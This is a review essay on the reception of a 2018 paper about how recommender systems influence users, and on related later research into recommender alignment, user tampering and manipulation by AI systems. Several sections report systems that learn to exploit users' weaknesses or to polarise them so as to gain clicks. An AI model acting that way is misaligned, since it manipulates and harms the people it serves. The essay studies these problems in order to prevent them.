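# How the 2018 Burr–Cristianini–Ladyman Paper on Software Agents and Their Users Has Been Received

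## What the 2018 paper argues and how often it is cited

Recommender systems are programs that select and rank videos, news stories, products and other items for users. People find much of what they read, watch and buy online through these systems, and the companies that run them often earn more when users click, watch or buy more. Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman (2018) built a general model of this situation in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. They asked how a program can control a person's behaviour when the program's reward depends on that behaviour, and how such control may affect the person in the long run.

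The paper was part of ThinkBIG, a European Research Council project that Cristianini directed. Burr was then a research associate in computer science at the University of Bristol, with a doctorate in the philosophy of cognitive science. Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence in the same department, had worked on machine learning and large-scale analysis of newspapers and social media, according to ThinkBIG's *People* page. Ladyman, a philosophy professor at Bristol, works mainly on the philosophy of science, according to the university's *Professor James Ladyman* page. He is best known for defending structural realism, roughly the view that science is a guide to the structure of the world rather than to the nature of its objects.

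AIhub's summary for general readers, *AI and human autonomy* (2020), presents the question as whether machines that persuade us affect our autonomy. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman were more cautious in the paper itself, where they wanted a clear framework for thinking about such machines and took no position on how much people ought to use them. They defended one substantive claim, that the kind of feedback these systems commonly learn from could steer people away from what benefits them.

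### The model

Burr and colleagues use the term intelligent software agent (ISA) for any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, acting on that model to reach its goals, and using the results to update the model. They adapted the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's account of learning agents in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. It covers fitness trackers, video games and tutoring programs as well as recommender systems. In the model, psychological-sounding terms like "goal" and "belief" refer to a utility function and a set of probability estimates. There is disagreement about whether these are enough to make a recommender system an agent.

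The paper focuses on cases where the ISA's environment includes a person. The ISA first chooses an action, such as which videos to recommend, in what order and with which pictures. The user then clicks on one or leaves. That response determines how much reward the ISA gets and gives it new data about what this user and similar users will do. The ISA updates its model and the cycle starts again.

The paper's running example of a reward is the click-through rate (CTR), the share of displayed items that users click, though any measure of success would fit the model. An ISA could ask people to rate what they saw, but watching what they do is usually easier, so most of the feedback is implicit, and users may not know they are giving it.

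To describe how an agent chooses, the authors take the standard formula for expected utility from decision theory:

EU(a, s_i) = Σ_j P(s_j | a, s_i) U(a, s_j)

Here a is an action from A, the set of actions open to the agent, and s_i is the current state of the agent's environment, from the set S of possible states. Each s_j, with j from 1 to n, is one of the n states that may come next. P(s_j | a, s_i) is the agent's estimate of the probability that taking action a in state s_i will lead to state s_j. The utility function U(a, s_j) gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Σ_j is the sum over all possible outcomes, so EU(a, s_i) is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent calculates it for every action in A and takes the action with the highest result. Burr and colleagues use "utility" as decision theorists do, without committing to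 an ethical theory about what is good for people.

If a click is worth 1 to a recommender system and anything else is worth 0, the expected utility of showing an item is the probability that the user clicks it. Google's advertising system, another of the paper's examples, combines the estimated probability that this user will click each candidate advertisement with the price of the click. It does this in the milliseconds that a web page takes to load.

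Real agents rarely do the whole calculation. Their information, time and computing power are limited, so they use heuristics, or rules of thumb. The economist Herbert Simon called this condition bounded rationality. It applies to both people and programs, though their heuristics are very different. A heuristic works well in the setting it came from but can fail elsewhere, and anyone who knows which heuristics a person relies on can use them to steer that person.

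The formula applies to both the ISA and the user, each with its own utility function. They cooperate where these functions agree and compete, as chess players do, to the degree that the functions differ.

### Four ways of steering a user

If the user also tries to pick the action with the highest expected utility, an ISA can change what the user does by changing part of that calculation. The paper's taxonomy groups the kinds of influence by which part they act on.

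Coercion acts on A, the set of actions. The ISA removes some of the user's options or attaches conditions to them: a viewer cannot skip a promotional video, or a service demands personal data before it lets anyone in. Deception leaves the options alone and acts on the user's estimate of U. A clickbait headline makes a link look more valuable than it is. The user reasons correctly from a false premise, the ISA gets its click, and the user gets nothing useful. (One could as well put the error in P, since the reader overestimates the probability that clicking leads to a good article. Little hangs on the choice.)

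Trading acts on the payoffs themselves. The ISA uses information about the user's goals to offer options that should raise both the user's utility and its own. A hotel site may ask whether location or price matters more, a social network may infer a user's interests from past choices, and the designers of a price-comparison site may assume that everybody wants the cheapest deal. Discounts also count as trading, since they make an option worth more to the buyer. Users gain mainly because they could never go through a whole catalogue on their own. But the ISA models the user's utility without adopting it as a goal, and benefits the user only as a means to raising its own utility. Their interests conflict when, for example, a paid video would bring in more revenue than a free one that suits the viewer better.

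Nudging leaves the options and incentives unchanged and describes them truthfully. It works through the biases and rules of thumb that users rely on, instead of a full calculation, when they make their final choice. An item may gain clicks because it comes first in the list, because the designers preselected it, or because it stirs up some emotion. A nudge can leave the user better or worse off, and according to the authors, its effect on autonomy varies from nudge to nudge.

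Burr and colleagues group trading and nudging together as persuasion, which they define as any influence on the user's actions that involves neither coercion nor deception. This definition is in line with usage in research on persuasive technology, but it is broader than ordinary usage, in which persuading people means giving them reasons. It covers influencing users through the placement of a button, for example. In the box summarizing their taxonomy, Burr and colleagues add that persuasion works by changing attitudes and beliefs. The definition in the main text does not require this, and a discount can influence what a user does without changing either.

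The categories are also less distinct than the formula makes them look. Attaching a condition to an option counts as coercion, but a price is also a condition, and the authors classify paid-for videos as trading. Whether a compulsory advertisement is coercion or a trade for a free service seems to depend on what the user was entitled to expect without it, and the formula has no term for that. The authors grant that some cases are hard. They mention a German antitrust case over whether Facebook had used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on personal data, or had merely offered terms that people were free to reject.

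### An invented example

An ISA can work exactly as its designers intended and still act against its user. In an invented example, a news recommender can show one story, either a useful article or a sensational one. Readers click the useful article with probability 0.10 and the sensational one with probability 0.25. A click is worth 1 to the recommender. A reader who clicks gains 5 from the useful article or loses 1 from the sensational one. If the reader doesn't click, both get 0.

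| Article shown | Probability of a click | ISA's expected utility | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.10 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 |
| Sensational | 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25 |

The ISA and the user rank the articles in opposite orders. Showing the sensational article a thousand times instead of the useful one brings the ISA 150 extra clicks and leaves readers 750 units worse off.

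A well-informed reader who maximised expected utility would not click on an article that leaves them worse off, so the 0.25 click probability needs an explanation, and the taxonomy offers two. It is deception if the headline promises something that the article lacks, and nudging if the headline is accurate and works by alarming people. It would be trading if an editor wrote a clearer headline for the useful article and its click probability rose to 0.30. The ISA would then do better by showing the useful article (0.30 against 0.25), and the reader's expected gain would be 1.50.

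Clicks are a poor proxy for benefit because the record of clicks doesn't include the 5 or the −1. An ISA that learns only from clicks will end up choosing the sensational article without any data on how much it harms the reader.

### Second-order effects and feedback loops

The model holds the user constant in this example and in all four kinds of influence above, though the ISA may adapt. Burr and colleagues call these four kinds first-order effects. A second-order effect is a lasting change in the user's beliefs (P) or utility function (U) that comes from repeated interaction with an ISA. Their example of a change in P is a reader who comes to mistake the opinions in a personalised feed for the general consensus, and their example of a change in U is behavioural addiction. Either change can happen without anyone intending it, because people, like ISAs, learn by trial and error, and each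 recommendation gives them some evidence about the world and some reward for coming back.

Feedback can amplify small changes of this sort. In a positive feedback loop, a change in one part of a system increases another part, which in turn increases the first, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls. In a negative feedback loop, a change triggers a response that pushes the system back towards its starting point. "Positive" and "negative" don't mean good and bad here. A search engine that answers a query completes a negative loop, because the user no longer needs the information and leaves. A video site may create a positive loop if each video increases the user's desire to watch another.

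In the paper's political example, a reader clicks on articles that fit their views, and the recommender system supplies more like them, which may be somewhat more extreme. The reader's views and clicks shift towards these articles, and the system learns from the new clicks. The equivalent in the invented example would be months of sensational stories that raise the click probability from 0.25 to 0.40.

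A change in U creates a further difficulty, because U is also used to measure the conflict between the ISA and the user. If the reader acquires a taste for sensational stories and the −1 becomes a 3, the reader's expected utility from the sensational article is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is higher than the 0.50 from the useful one. The ISA and the user now prefer the same article, so the formula no longer shows a conflict, even though the agreement came from a change in the reader.

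Burr and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence on how much of this was happening in 2018 was mixed. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic's *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015) found that Facebook's ranking algorithm slightly reduced how much opposing political content people saw, and that the makeup of people's own networks limited it more. Flaxman, Goel and Rao's *Filter bubbles, echo chambers, and online news consumption* (2016) examined the browsing histories of 50,000 readers in the United States. It found that reaching articles through social media or search was associated with more ideological segregation but also with more exposure to opposing views, and that the effects were modest. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Is the internet causing political polarization?* (2017) found that polarisation had grown most in the groups least likely to use the internet,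 and more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39. This is hard to reconcile with the internet being the main cause, though it could still have played a smaller role. Burr and colleagues considered the evidence on addiction inconclusive. They had a plausible mechanism and a case for studying it, but had not demonstrated an effect.

They also considered adding negative feedback on purpose as a remedy. A news recommender could occasionally show opposing opinions, and a game could limit the rewards it gives players at risk of addiction. They saw several obstacles. Some people value a closed circle; members of minority groups, for instance, may want a place to discuss their identity without fear of criticism. Correcting a political belief may strengthen it, although researchers disagree about how often that happens. And a company whose revenue depends on engagement has little reason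 to make its system less engaging, so the change might require regulation or a different business model.

### The citation record

The paper appeared online in the journal *Minds and Machines* in September 2018. In July 2026 the University of Bristol's page for the paper showed 170 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and 863 downloads from the university's repository. Bristol also submitted the paper to the United Kingdom's 2021 assessment of university research, whose records list it under philosophy rather than computer science.

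These are respectable numbers for a forty-page conceptual article, but they measure only how often other works cite it. A work that rebuilds the model counts the same as one that rejects the whole approach, or one that cites the paper in passing among several references for the claim that recommender systems influence people. The numbers also leave out researchers who studied the same problem without citing the paper.

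## Clicks, real preferences and research on aligning recommender systems

A click shows that an item was attractive enough to click, but not why. Burr and colleagues suspected that systems trained on clicks learn what users cannot resist instead of what they really want. This goes against the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. Whether the theory is true doesn't matter to a company that only wants to predict the next click, but it matters a good deal to anyone who defends a recommender system by saying that users keep choosing what it offers.

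### What people click and what they want

One of Burr and colleagues' two pieces of evidence came from Time Well Spent, a campaign for less distracting technology, and Moment, an app that records how long people use their phones. Facebook users spent an average of 59 minutes a day on it, and 64% regretted their use. People also seemed to feel the most regret about the apps they spent the most time on. This is suggestive, but people who install an app to track their phone use are probably more worried about it than most. Someone who regrets an hour on Facebook may regret only the last forty minutes, and people use Facebook for messages and events as well as for its recommendations.

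The other was Cristianini's 2012 study with Hensinger and Flaounas. They collected the most-clicked articles from the "Top Stories" sections of six news outlets, including the BBC, and paired them with less popular articles from the same section on the same day. They trained a model on the titles and short descriptions to score how appealing an article looked. On new pairs, the model picked the more popular article more often than chance. When they used the scores learned from BBC readers to rank 33 British and American outlets, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* came out above the BBC.

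To explain why these people don't just read the tabloids, Burr and colleagues suggested that they don't look for tabloid-style stories but cannot resist them when they appear. Readers may instead choose the BBC because they trust it, which a headline doesn't show, and then click on its liveliest stories. Such readers would have consistent preferences and no weakness to exploit. The study also didn't observe anyone choosing a tabloid over the BBC, and its ranking is extrapolated from choices among the BBC's own articles.

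A better test would ask users about the items a ranking algorithm chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the tweets the engagement-based algorithm selected for each user with those the user would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

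This supports the conjecture that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want, at least for political content on one platform. It does not directly show that users were unable to resist, because people may have good reasons to share or answer a tweet they dislike. It also does not show whether the tweets lastingly changed anyone's preferences. Milli and colleagues also explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, which reduced angry and partisan content but risked reinforcing echo chambers.

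### Inverse reward design and its limits

For a possible solution to the value alignment problem, Burr and colleagues turned to *Inverse Reward Design* by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017). Its starting point is that designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind and leave things out. A robot that takes the function literally may then behave badly somewhere new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted:

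P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) P(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward function, w̃ is the proxy that the designer wrote, and M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind. P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot takes the proxy into account. P(w̃ | w, M̃) is the probability that a designer who wanted w would have written w̃ for that environment. It is higher when the resulting behaviour scores better under w. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

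In their main illustration, a designer writes a reward for terrain made of grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. This proxy reward contains no information about lava, so many candidates for the true reward remain, including some that penalize lava heavily. A robot that plans cautiously across these candidates goes around the lava.

The same reasoning can be applied to the invented news recommender of the previous section, which earned more clicks from a sensational article than from a useful one. Suppose its designers chose clicks as the reward after trying it only on ordinary articles, where clicks and benefit to readers went together. They might have wanted clicks for their own sake, in which case the useful article is worth 0.10 and the sensational one 0.25. Or they might have wanted to benefit readers, in which case the values are 0.50 and −0.25. If p is the probability that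 they wanted clicks, the useful article is the better choice when

0.10p + 0.50(1 − p) > 0.25p − 0.25(1 − p),

which holds for any p below 5/6. So the recommender should show the useful article unless it has strong evidence that clicks were the real aim. The calculation takes for granted that the two scales are comparable, and that the recommender has some estimate of how each article affects readers. Clicks alone don't provide one.

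Burr and colleagues describe inverse reward design as estimating the user's reward function from the user's behaviour. That is closer to inverse reinforcement learning, a related family of methods. In inverse reward design, the evidence is the reward that the designer wrote. If a company knows that sensational headlines attract clicks and still chooses clicks as the reward, the natural inference is that it wants clicks. The method would then align the recommender system with the company's goals, even if users want something else.

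Burr and colleagues raised doubts that apply to both methods, the first of which concerns the psychology of choice. In the account Daniel Kahneman popularized, people make decisions with a fast system that runs on habit and emotion and a slower, deliberative one, and either may produce a given click. Burr and colleagues asked which system an ISA should align with, and whether it could separate a person's goals from their weaknesses by observation alone. They added that some users may not know their goals, or may have nothing that could properly be called a goal. Uncertainty makes an ISA more careful, but the ISA can't work out which clicks to discount from that uncertainty or from more clicks. It needs other evidence, such as what people say on reflection.

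Their second doubt concerns conflicts between users. On a ride-sharing app, for example, the driver wants a high fare and the passenger wants a low one. Burr and colleagues concluded that alignment with users' values would not work here, because the ISA has to favour one party at the other's expense. This seems too strong, since both parties gain from any fare between the least the driver would accept and the most the passenger would pay, and an aligned app could at least find such fares. But learning what each party wants won't settle how to divide the gain. The app would also need a principle of fairness or a procedure for reaching agreement.

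### The recommender alignment papers

Vendrov and Nixon (2019) took up the same problem in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. They argued that popular recommender systems optimise metrics only weakly correlated with what users care about, and should aim instead at what users would choose with more information and more time to think. One reason they gave for this work was that it would help align more advanced AI.

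Vendrov and Nixon also tried to estimate the size of the problem. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better alignment improved that time by 1%, the gain would be a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is an assumption, and they allowed that the total could be a hundred times too high or too low.

In the discussion under the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the evidence of harm was thin, and in 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that it was "quite weak and speculative". An engineer who had worked on Netflix's recommender system wrote that they didn't know how to measure alignment at all. For example, people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix followed their stated preferences and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear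 whether it had served them better or worse. The engineer thought that subscriptions should keep Netflix roughly aligned with its users, since people pay for what they want. That is a fair reply to criticism of clicks, but subscribing is also a choice that people can regret.

Shah also doubted that considered judgments would be a safe target. A system has to predict most of them from a limited sample, and may predict badly for people unlike those in the sample. People may also judge their own habits too harshly, ask the service to remove all the "unvirtuous fun", and then stop using it.

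*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), a workshop paper on what it called the recommender alignment problem, nonetheless made asking users for their considered judgments one of its main proposals. It suggested showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and asking, after some reflection, how well it matched their goals. A later version with the same title (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) lists as authors Vendrov and Nixon, whose employer had earlier withheld their names. It adds that many problems ease when users express their intentions more clearly, as they do in a search engine.

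Both versions describe how companies dealt with bad proxies. Designers notice a problem such as clickbait, build a way to detect it, and adjust the ranking to reduce it. Yahoo and Facebook began to measure how long people stayed on a page after clicking, and Facebook later trained classifiers on examples of clickbait that people had labelled. Stray and colleagues thought this worked for many individual problems but left designers always reacting to the latest one. Replacing clicks with time spent, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers also tend to fix the problems that they and their friends happen to notice.

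Neither version cites the 2018 paper. Both recommend inverse reward design as a way of combining metrics. Burr and colleagues also drew on the inverse reward design paper, but the researchers on recommender alignment did not need the 2018 paper to find it, since Hadfield-Menell co-wrote it and both versions. For the ethics of recommender systems, the researchers refer readers to a review by Milano, Taddeo and Floridi. Vendrov and Nixon's post does not name Burr and colleagues and has no reference list.

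*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) is the largest work in this line of research. Its authors came from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. They listed 31 values, from entertainment and privacy to civic engagement, and suggested ways to measure and design for most of them. For example, well-being could be measured with an established questionnaire on life satisfaction and supported with limits on screen time. They chose to discuss values instead of harms because telling a news recommender to avoid false stories gives it no basis for choosing among true ones.

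Stray and colleagues also raised a harder version of Burr and colleagues' question about whose judgment to follow, in which the user's stated preference is the dangerous one. If a system can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research shows that dieting videos make such people worse, may it refuse to show videos the person has asked for? They left the question open and counted feedback that doesn't depend on behaviour among the field's unsolved problems. Their list of values came from compilations and experts, with some input from user research. According to the published version of 2024, almost everyone at the workshop that helped refine the list was based in the United States.

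Neither the 2022 preprint nor the 2024 article cites the 2018 paper. They do cite two works on how recommendations may change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy, a problem that Burr and colleagues had raised in a different form.

### When changing the user pays

Burr and colleagues treated preference change as a side effect of rewarding an ISA for immediate actions. They mentioned reinforcement learning as one way to train such systems but did not ask what happens if the reward covers a long series of interactions.

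An invented example shows why the time horizon matters. A reader clicks on neutral articles with probability 0.20 and on a provocative article with probability 0.10, but after seeing the provocative article, the reader clicks on partisan articles with probability 0.40. A system rewarded for one recommendation at a time will show the neutral article. Over ten recommendations, however, neutral articles bring 2 expected clicks, while one provocative article followed by nine partisan ones brings 0.10 + 9 × 0.40 = 3.7, so a system rewarded for total clicks does better by changing the reader.

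In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) studied this incentive and named it user tampering. They described media recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action earns a reward and affects which state comes next. They drew it as a causal influence diagram, whose arrows link decisions, rewards and other variables. One path runs from an early recommendation to the user's later preferences, and from there to later clicks and reward. Where such a path exists, a system that maximises total reward may gain by influencing the user's preferences.

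They argued that remedies for similar kinds of tampering don't carry over to recommender systems. One can try to stop a robot from interfering with the device that records its reward, but a recommender system's reward comes from the user's reactions, which the system is designed to influence.

To see whether an ordinary algorithm would find the strategy, Evans and Kasirzadeh ran a simulation with Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

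Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. At γ = 0, only the immediate click matters. If the invented example continues forever, provoking the reader yields more discounted reward than not doing so once γ is above 1/3.

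The simulated recommender could offer left-wing, centrist or right-wing content. It learned to identify which way a user leaned, polarise the user, and then supply the content that the polarised user reliably clicked. A baseline policy that did not polarise anyone earned a similar reward. One can take this as good news, since avoiding the manipulation would have reduced the reward only slightly. It also means that the algorithm learned to manipulate users even though doing so brought no large advantage.

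The result is relevant to a disagreement between Vendrov and Shah in the comments on the 2019 post. Vendrov thought that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards a goal. Shah replied that most such systems are better understood as repeating what worked before. Q-learning fits Shah's description, but it can still learn to tamper without foresight, because its update passes credit for later clicks back to the recommendations that made them likely. The simulation cannot establish whether real people respond as its users did, since the researchers wrote the rules by which those users changed. In 2021, Stray and colleagues considered the evidence that recommender systems create filter bubbles to be weak.

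In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to manipulate users. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender system, and penalised changes that went too far from a "safe" course, such as how preferences would have developed without the system's interference. In simulations, the penalised systems avoided manipulation and still produced engagement. The baseline is difficult to choose because people's tastes can also change for the better, and a system that holds them to their natural course may keep them from discovering something they would come to enjoy, such as jazz.

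### Negative feedback as a remedy

The penalty is a form of negative feedback, which Burr and colleagues had considered as a remedy in 2018. They saw practical obstacles and also worried about autonomy. A recommender system might encourage people to deliberate, for instance by asking them to pause before sharing, but critics in the Kantian tradition object that even this fails to treat people as already able to reason for themselves. Burr and colleagues also asked whether a company would be coercing users by promoting a healthier diet of news over clickbait.

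They doubted that regulation could avoid these questions. A regulator who requires negative feedback on people's reading habits has to decide what counts as too much of something, and whether society's well-being should come before the individual's.

Users could choose the setting themselves. Vendrov and Nixon imagined a monthly summary of how someone had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, with a simple way to specify the division they would like. The system would then steer its recommendations towards that target. This answers much of the worry about autonomy, because the correction serves an aim that the user has stated on reflection. But hardly anyone adjusts such controls, so most users would get the company's default. Vendrov and Nixon said that hardly anyone used Facebook's existing options, and the Netflix engineer reported that customisation often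 fails for the same reason.

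## Nudging, manipulation and digital wellbeing

A default that hardly anyone changes is a nudge, because it leaves every option open but still determines what most people get. Whether this interferes with their autonomy depends on what autonomy requires, which philosophers dispute.

Burr and colleagues describe two families of accounts of autonomy. Both treat autonomy as the ability to govern one's own behaviour, which outside control can limit. Procedural accounts concern how a person reaches a decision. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's version, people govern themselves when the desires they act on fit their higher-order desires, or desires about what to want. Someone who gives in to a craving for another episode while wishing the craving would go away falls short of this. Substantive-relational accounts also consider the real opportunities that a person's social and material surroundings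 provide.

### How nudges affect autonomy

Nudges usually work through habits and quick reactions, so they can bypass the deliberation in which a person might have asked whether a choice fits their higher-order desires. An ISA can also learn which nudges work on a particular person by trying different messages and keeping whatever works, whereas a government that sends everyone the same reminder learns only the average response. Burr and colleagues mention app developers who monitor players' attention and adjust a game just before a player loses interest and quits, probably to keep people near the parts that cost money.

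Burr and colleagues' main evidence that tailoring works is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, a series of online studies with 3.5 million people. Messages that matched a person's level of extraversion or openness to experience brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Burr and colleagues called this clear evidence that ISAs could use such a technique to significantly control behaviour. But the percentages are relative. If 10 people in 1,000 click on an untailored advertisement, a 40% increase means that 14 click on the tailored one. That may be worth a lot to an advertiser without giving it much control over any one person. The studies also tailored messages to broad personality traits, so they don't show how well an ISA could influence a user by learning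 from that person's whole history.

Other nudges, such as a request to pause before sharing, encourage deliberation. The philosopher Neil Levy calls them "nudges to reason". A nudge can also point out options the user didn't know about, which matters on a substantive-relational account. Defaults do neither, because they take the user out of the decision on the assumption that the user wants the default outcome anyway.

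Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in their book *Nudge* (2008), pointed out that every choice has to be presented in some way, and that any presentation will influence people. Burr and colleagues infer that an ISA cannot avoid nudging users towards its own goals. This goes too far. The first item in any list will probably get some extra clicks, but a system can order its list by date without learning which order gets the most clicks from each user.

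### Four combinations

A nudge can promote or restrict autonomy, and it can raise or lower the user's utility. Burr and colleagues turn these four combinations into questions to ask about a particular nudge. The last column of the table adds invented examples from a news app.

| Autonomy | Utility | Example in the paper | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted | Raised | A free, informed choice that turns out well | The app shows who wrote each article and how long it is, and the reader picks a better one |
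| Restricted | Raised | A paternalistic default that benefits the user | The app silences alerts at night by default, and the reader sleeps better |
| Promoted | Lowered | Ignoring valuable recommendations to browse the full catalogue | The app invites the reader to look through every section, and half an hour later they have found nothing as good as the first recommendation |
| Restricted | Lowered | A coercive or deceptive nudge with no valuable outcome | The next video starts by itself, and the reader stays up watching things they regret |

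The paper's example of the last combination contradicts its own definition of a nudge, which excludes coercion and deception. The combination itself is sound, because the autoplaying video requires no deception and removes no option, since the reader can always press stop.

A nudge's place in the table can depend on which account of autonomy is used. Suppose the reader with the silent phone has long wanted to stop checking the news at night. The default bypassed their deliberation, but it also brought their behaviour into line with a higher-order desire. It therefore restricted their autonomy if autonomy requires deliberation, but promoted it if autonomy requires only acting in line with higher-order desires. The expected utility formula has no term for autonomy, so it can't be used to choose between these answers.

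### Wellbeing and the interests of others

The four combinations also depend on someone being able to say what is good for the user. Burr took up that problem with Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi in *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* (2020), a review of the literature on how digital technologies affect what it means to live a life that is good for a person. They organised the review by four areas of life: health; education and employment; government and social development; and media and entertainment. Three themes recurred across these areas: personalisation, autonomy, and the design of technology to support wellbeing, which its advocates call positive computing.

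The review cites the 2018 paper twice, both times on autonomy. One passage concerns technologies that learn people's preferences and steer them towards set goals, and the other says that automated decisions don't always limit autonomy. Neither uses the taxonomy or the four combinations. But the review does give a reason to treat autonomy and utility separately. Burr, Taddeo and Floridi quote the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the freedom to choose may matter in itself, and that people have no obligation to seek only their own wellbeing.

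They also consider what happens after a nudge has worked. Apps often rely on extrinsic motivation, such as a reward or some other outside reason to act. This can change behaviour in the short term without helping people develop motives of their own. A fitness tracker might get someone to exercise every day for a month but leave them no more likely to exercise without it.

Burr, Taddeo and Floridi found no generally accepted theory of wellbeing for designers to work from. A design that suits a person with dementia will probably differ from one that suits a healthy child. Even software meant to help, such as a system that scans patients' social media posts for suicidal thoughts, may be unable to tell a warning sign from a disclosure that is helping the patient. A clinician who intervenes by mistake may do harm by intruding on the patient's privacy and autonomy. A company that replaced clicks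 with a wellbeing score would still be using a proxy. The review describes a similar problem in the workplace, where managers can overlook people's values and professional identity because their systems can't record them as numbers.

Hermann (2021), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, cites the 2018 paper, among other works, for the idea that personalised recommendations can serve as nudges, which may save customers time and effort or expose them to deceptive content. Hermann then proposes using nudges for good purposes. For example, an online shop could recommend sustainable alternatives to conventional products, or respond to signs of compulsive buying with a notice about the consequences. To protect autonomy, Hermann prefers nudges that change the information customers see over nudges that rearrange their options, but concedes that the informational kind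 is less successful.

This uses "nudge" more loosely than the taxonomy allows, since a recommendation that helps customers find what they want would count as trading. The proposal also covers people whom the four combinations leave out. If a customer wants a cheap coat and the shop steers them to a more expensive one made with less pollution, the customer's utility may fall while other people benefit, but the four combinations include only the customer's loss.

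*Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) found the same gap in the literature it reviewed, where user-centred approaches considered only the person receiving the recommendation. Hermann also draws on this review to point out that people cannot fully protect their privacy by withholding their own data, because a system can make inferences about one customer from data about others. This limit is relevant to personalised nudging.

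Later writers disagree about how much better design can achieve. del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, connect the problem with value sensitive design, an approach that takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, argues that building ethical principles into algorithms is necessary but inadequate, and that regulation and education are also needed. Machidon also worries about what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, in which people who let algorithms choose for them may become worse at seeking out other views and judging for themselves. In the terms of the 2018 paper, this would be a second-order effect on autonomy, and anyone who assessed nudges one at a time could miss it because each might be harmless. The case for it so far rests largely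 on an analogy with how automation eroded manual crafts, rather than on a measured loss of judgement.

### Manipulation as a missing category

The taxonomy has no category for manipulation. Its broad definition of persuasion covers both a good argument and a nudge that exploits a known weakness, though many people would call such a nudge manipulative. According to Machidon, Tristan Harris, a campaigner for more humane technology, describes social media recommendation algorithms as persuasive technologies that manipulate users' attention through nudges.

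Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. They argue that it differs from persuasion and coercion mainly because it is hidden. Manipulation threatens autonomy, on their account, because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it.

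Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, quote this definition and ask what manipulation would mean when a system's designers never intended it. They do not cite the 2018 paper. Drawing on earlier definitions, they describe manipulation along four axes:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
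- **Intent:** whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve an objective.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Carroll and colleagues do not define manipulation because every axis raises difficulties. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it, and one that behaves at random could manipulate someone without any incentive. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but if intent isn't required, a single accident during random exploration might count as manipulation. Covertness seems likely to be a requirement, though it is unclear how much people must fail to understand, and asking them whether they noticed an influence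 may prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires deciding what would have happened without the system and which changes in a person are bad.

The game that changes just before a player quits shows how the approaches differ. Burr and colleagues discuss it as a nudge, which makes it persuasion. On the four axes, there is an incentive if longer play brings in more money, and the influence is covert if players don't know that the game monitors them for signs of boredom. The harm varies, since one player may have a better evening and another may spend money they can't spare. There is intent if the developers planned the adjustment. Intent is harder to judge if the system discovered the adjustment by trial and error, which is the case that concerns Carroll and colleagues.

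The four combinations partly solve this problem. A nudge that restricts autonomy and lowers utility comes close to what people usually mean by harmful manipulation. But the combinations don't depend on whether the influence is hidden. Burr and colleagues observe that nudges tend to work below conscious awareness, but don't use this as a criterion. A default that a company announces could therefore get the same assessment as one it conceals, while under the hidden-influence account their assessments would be very different.

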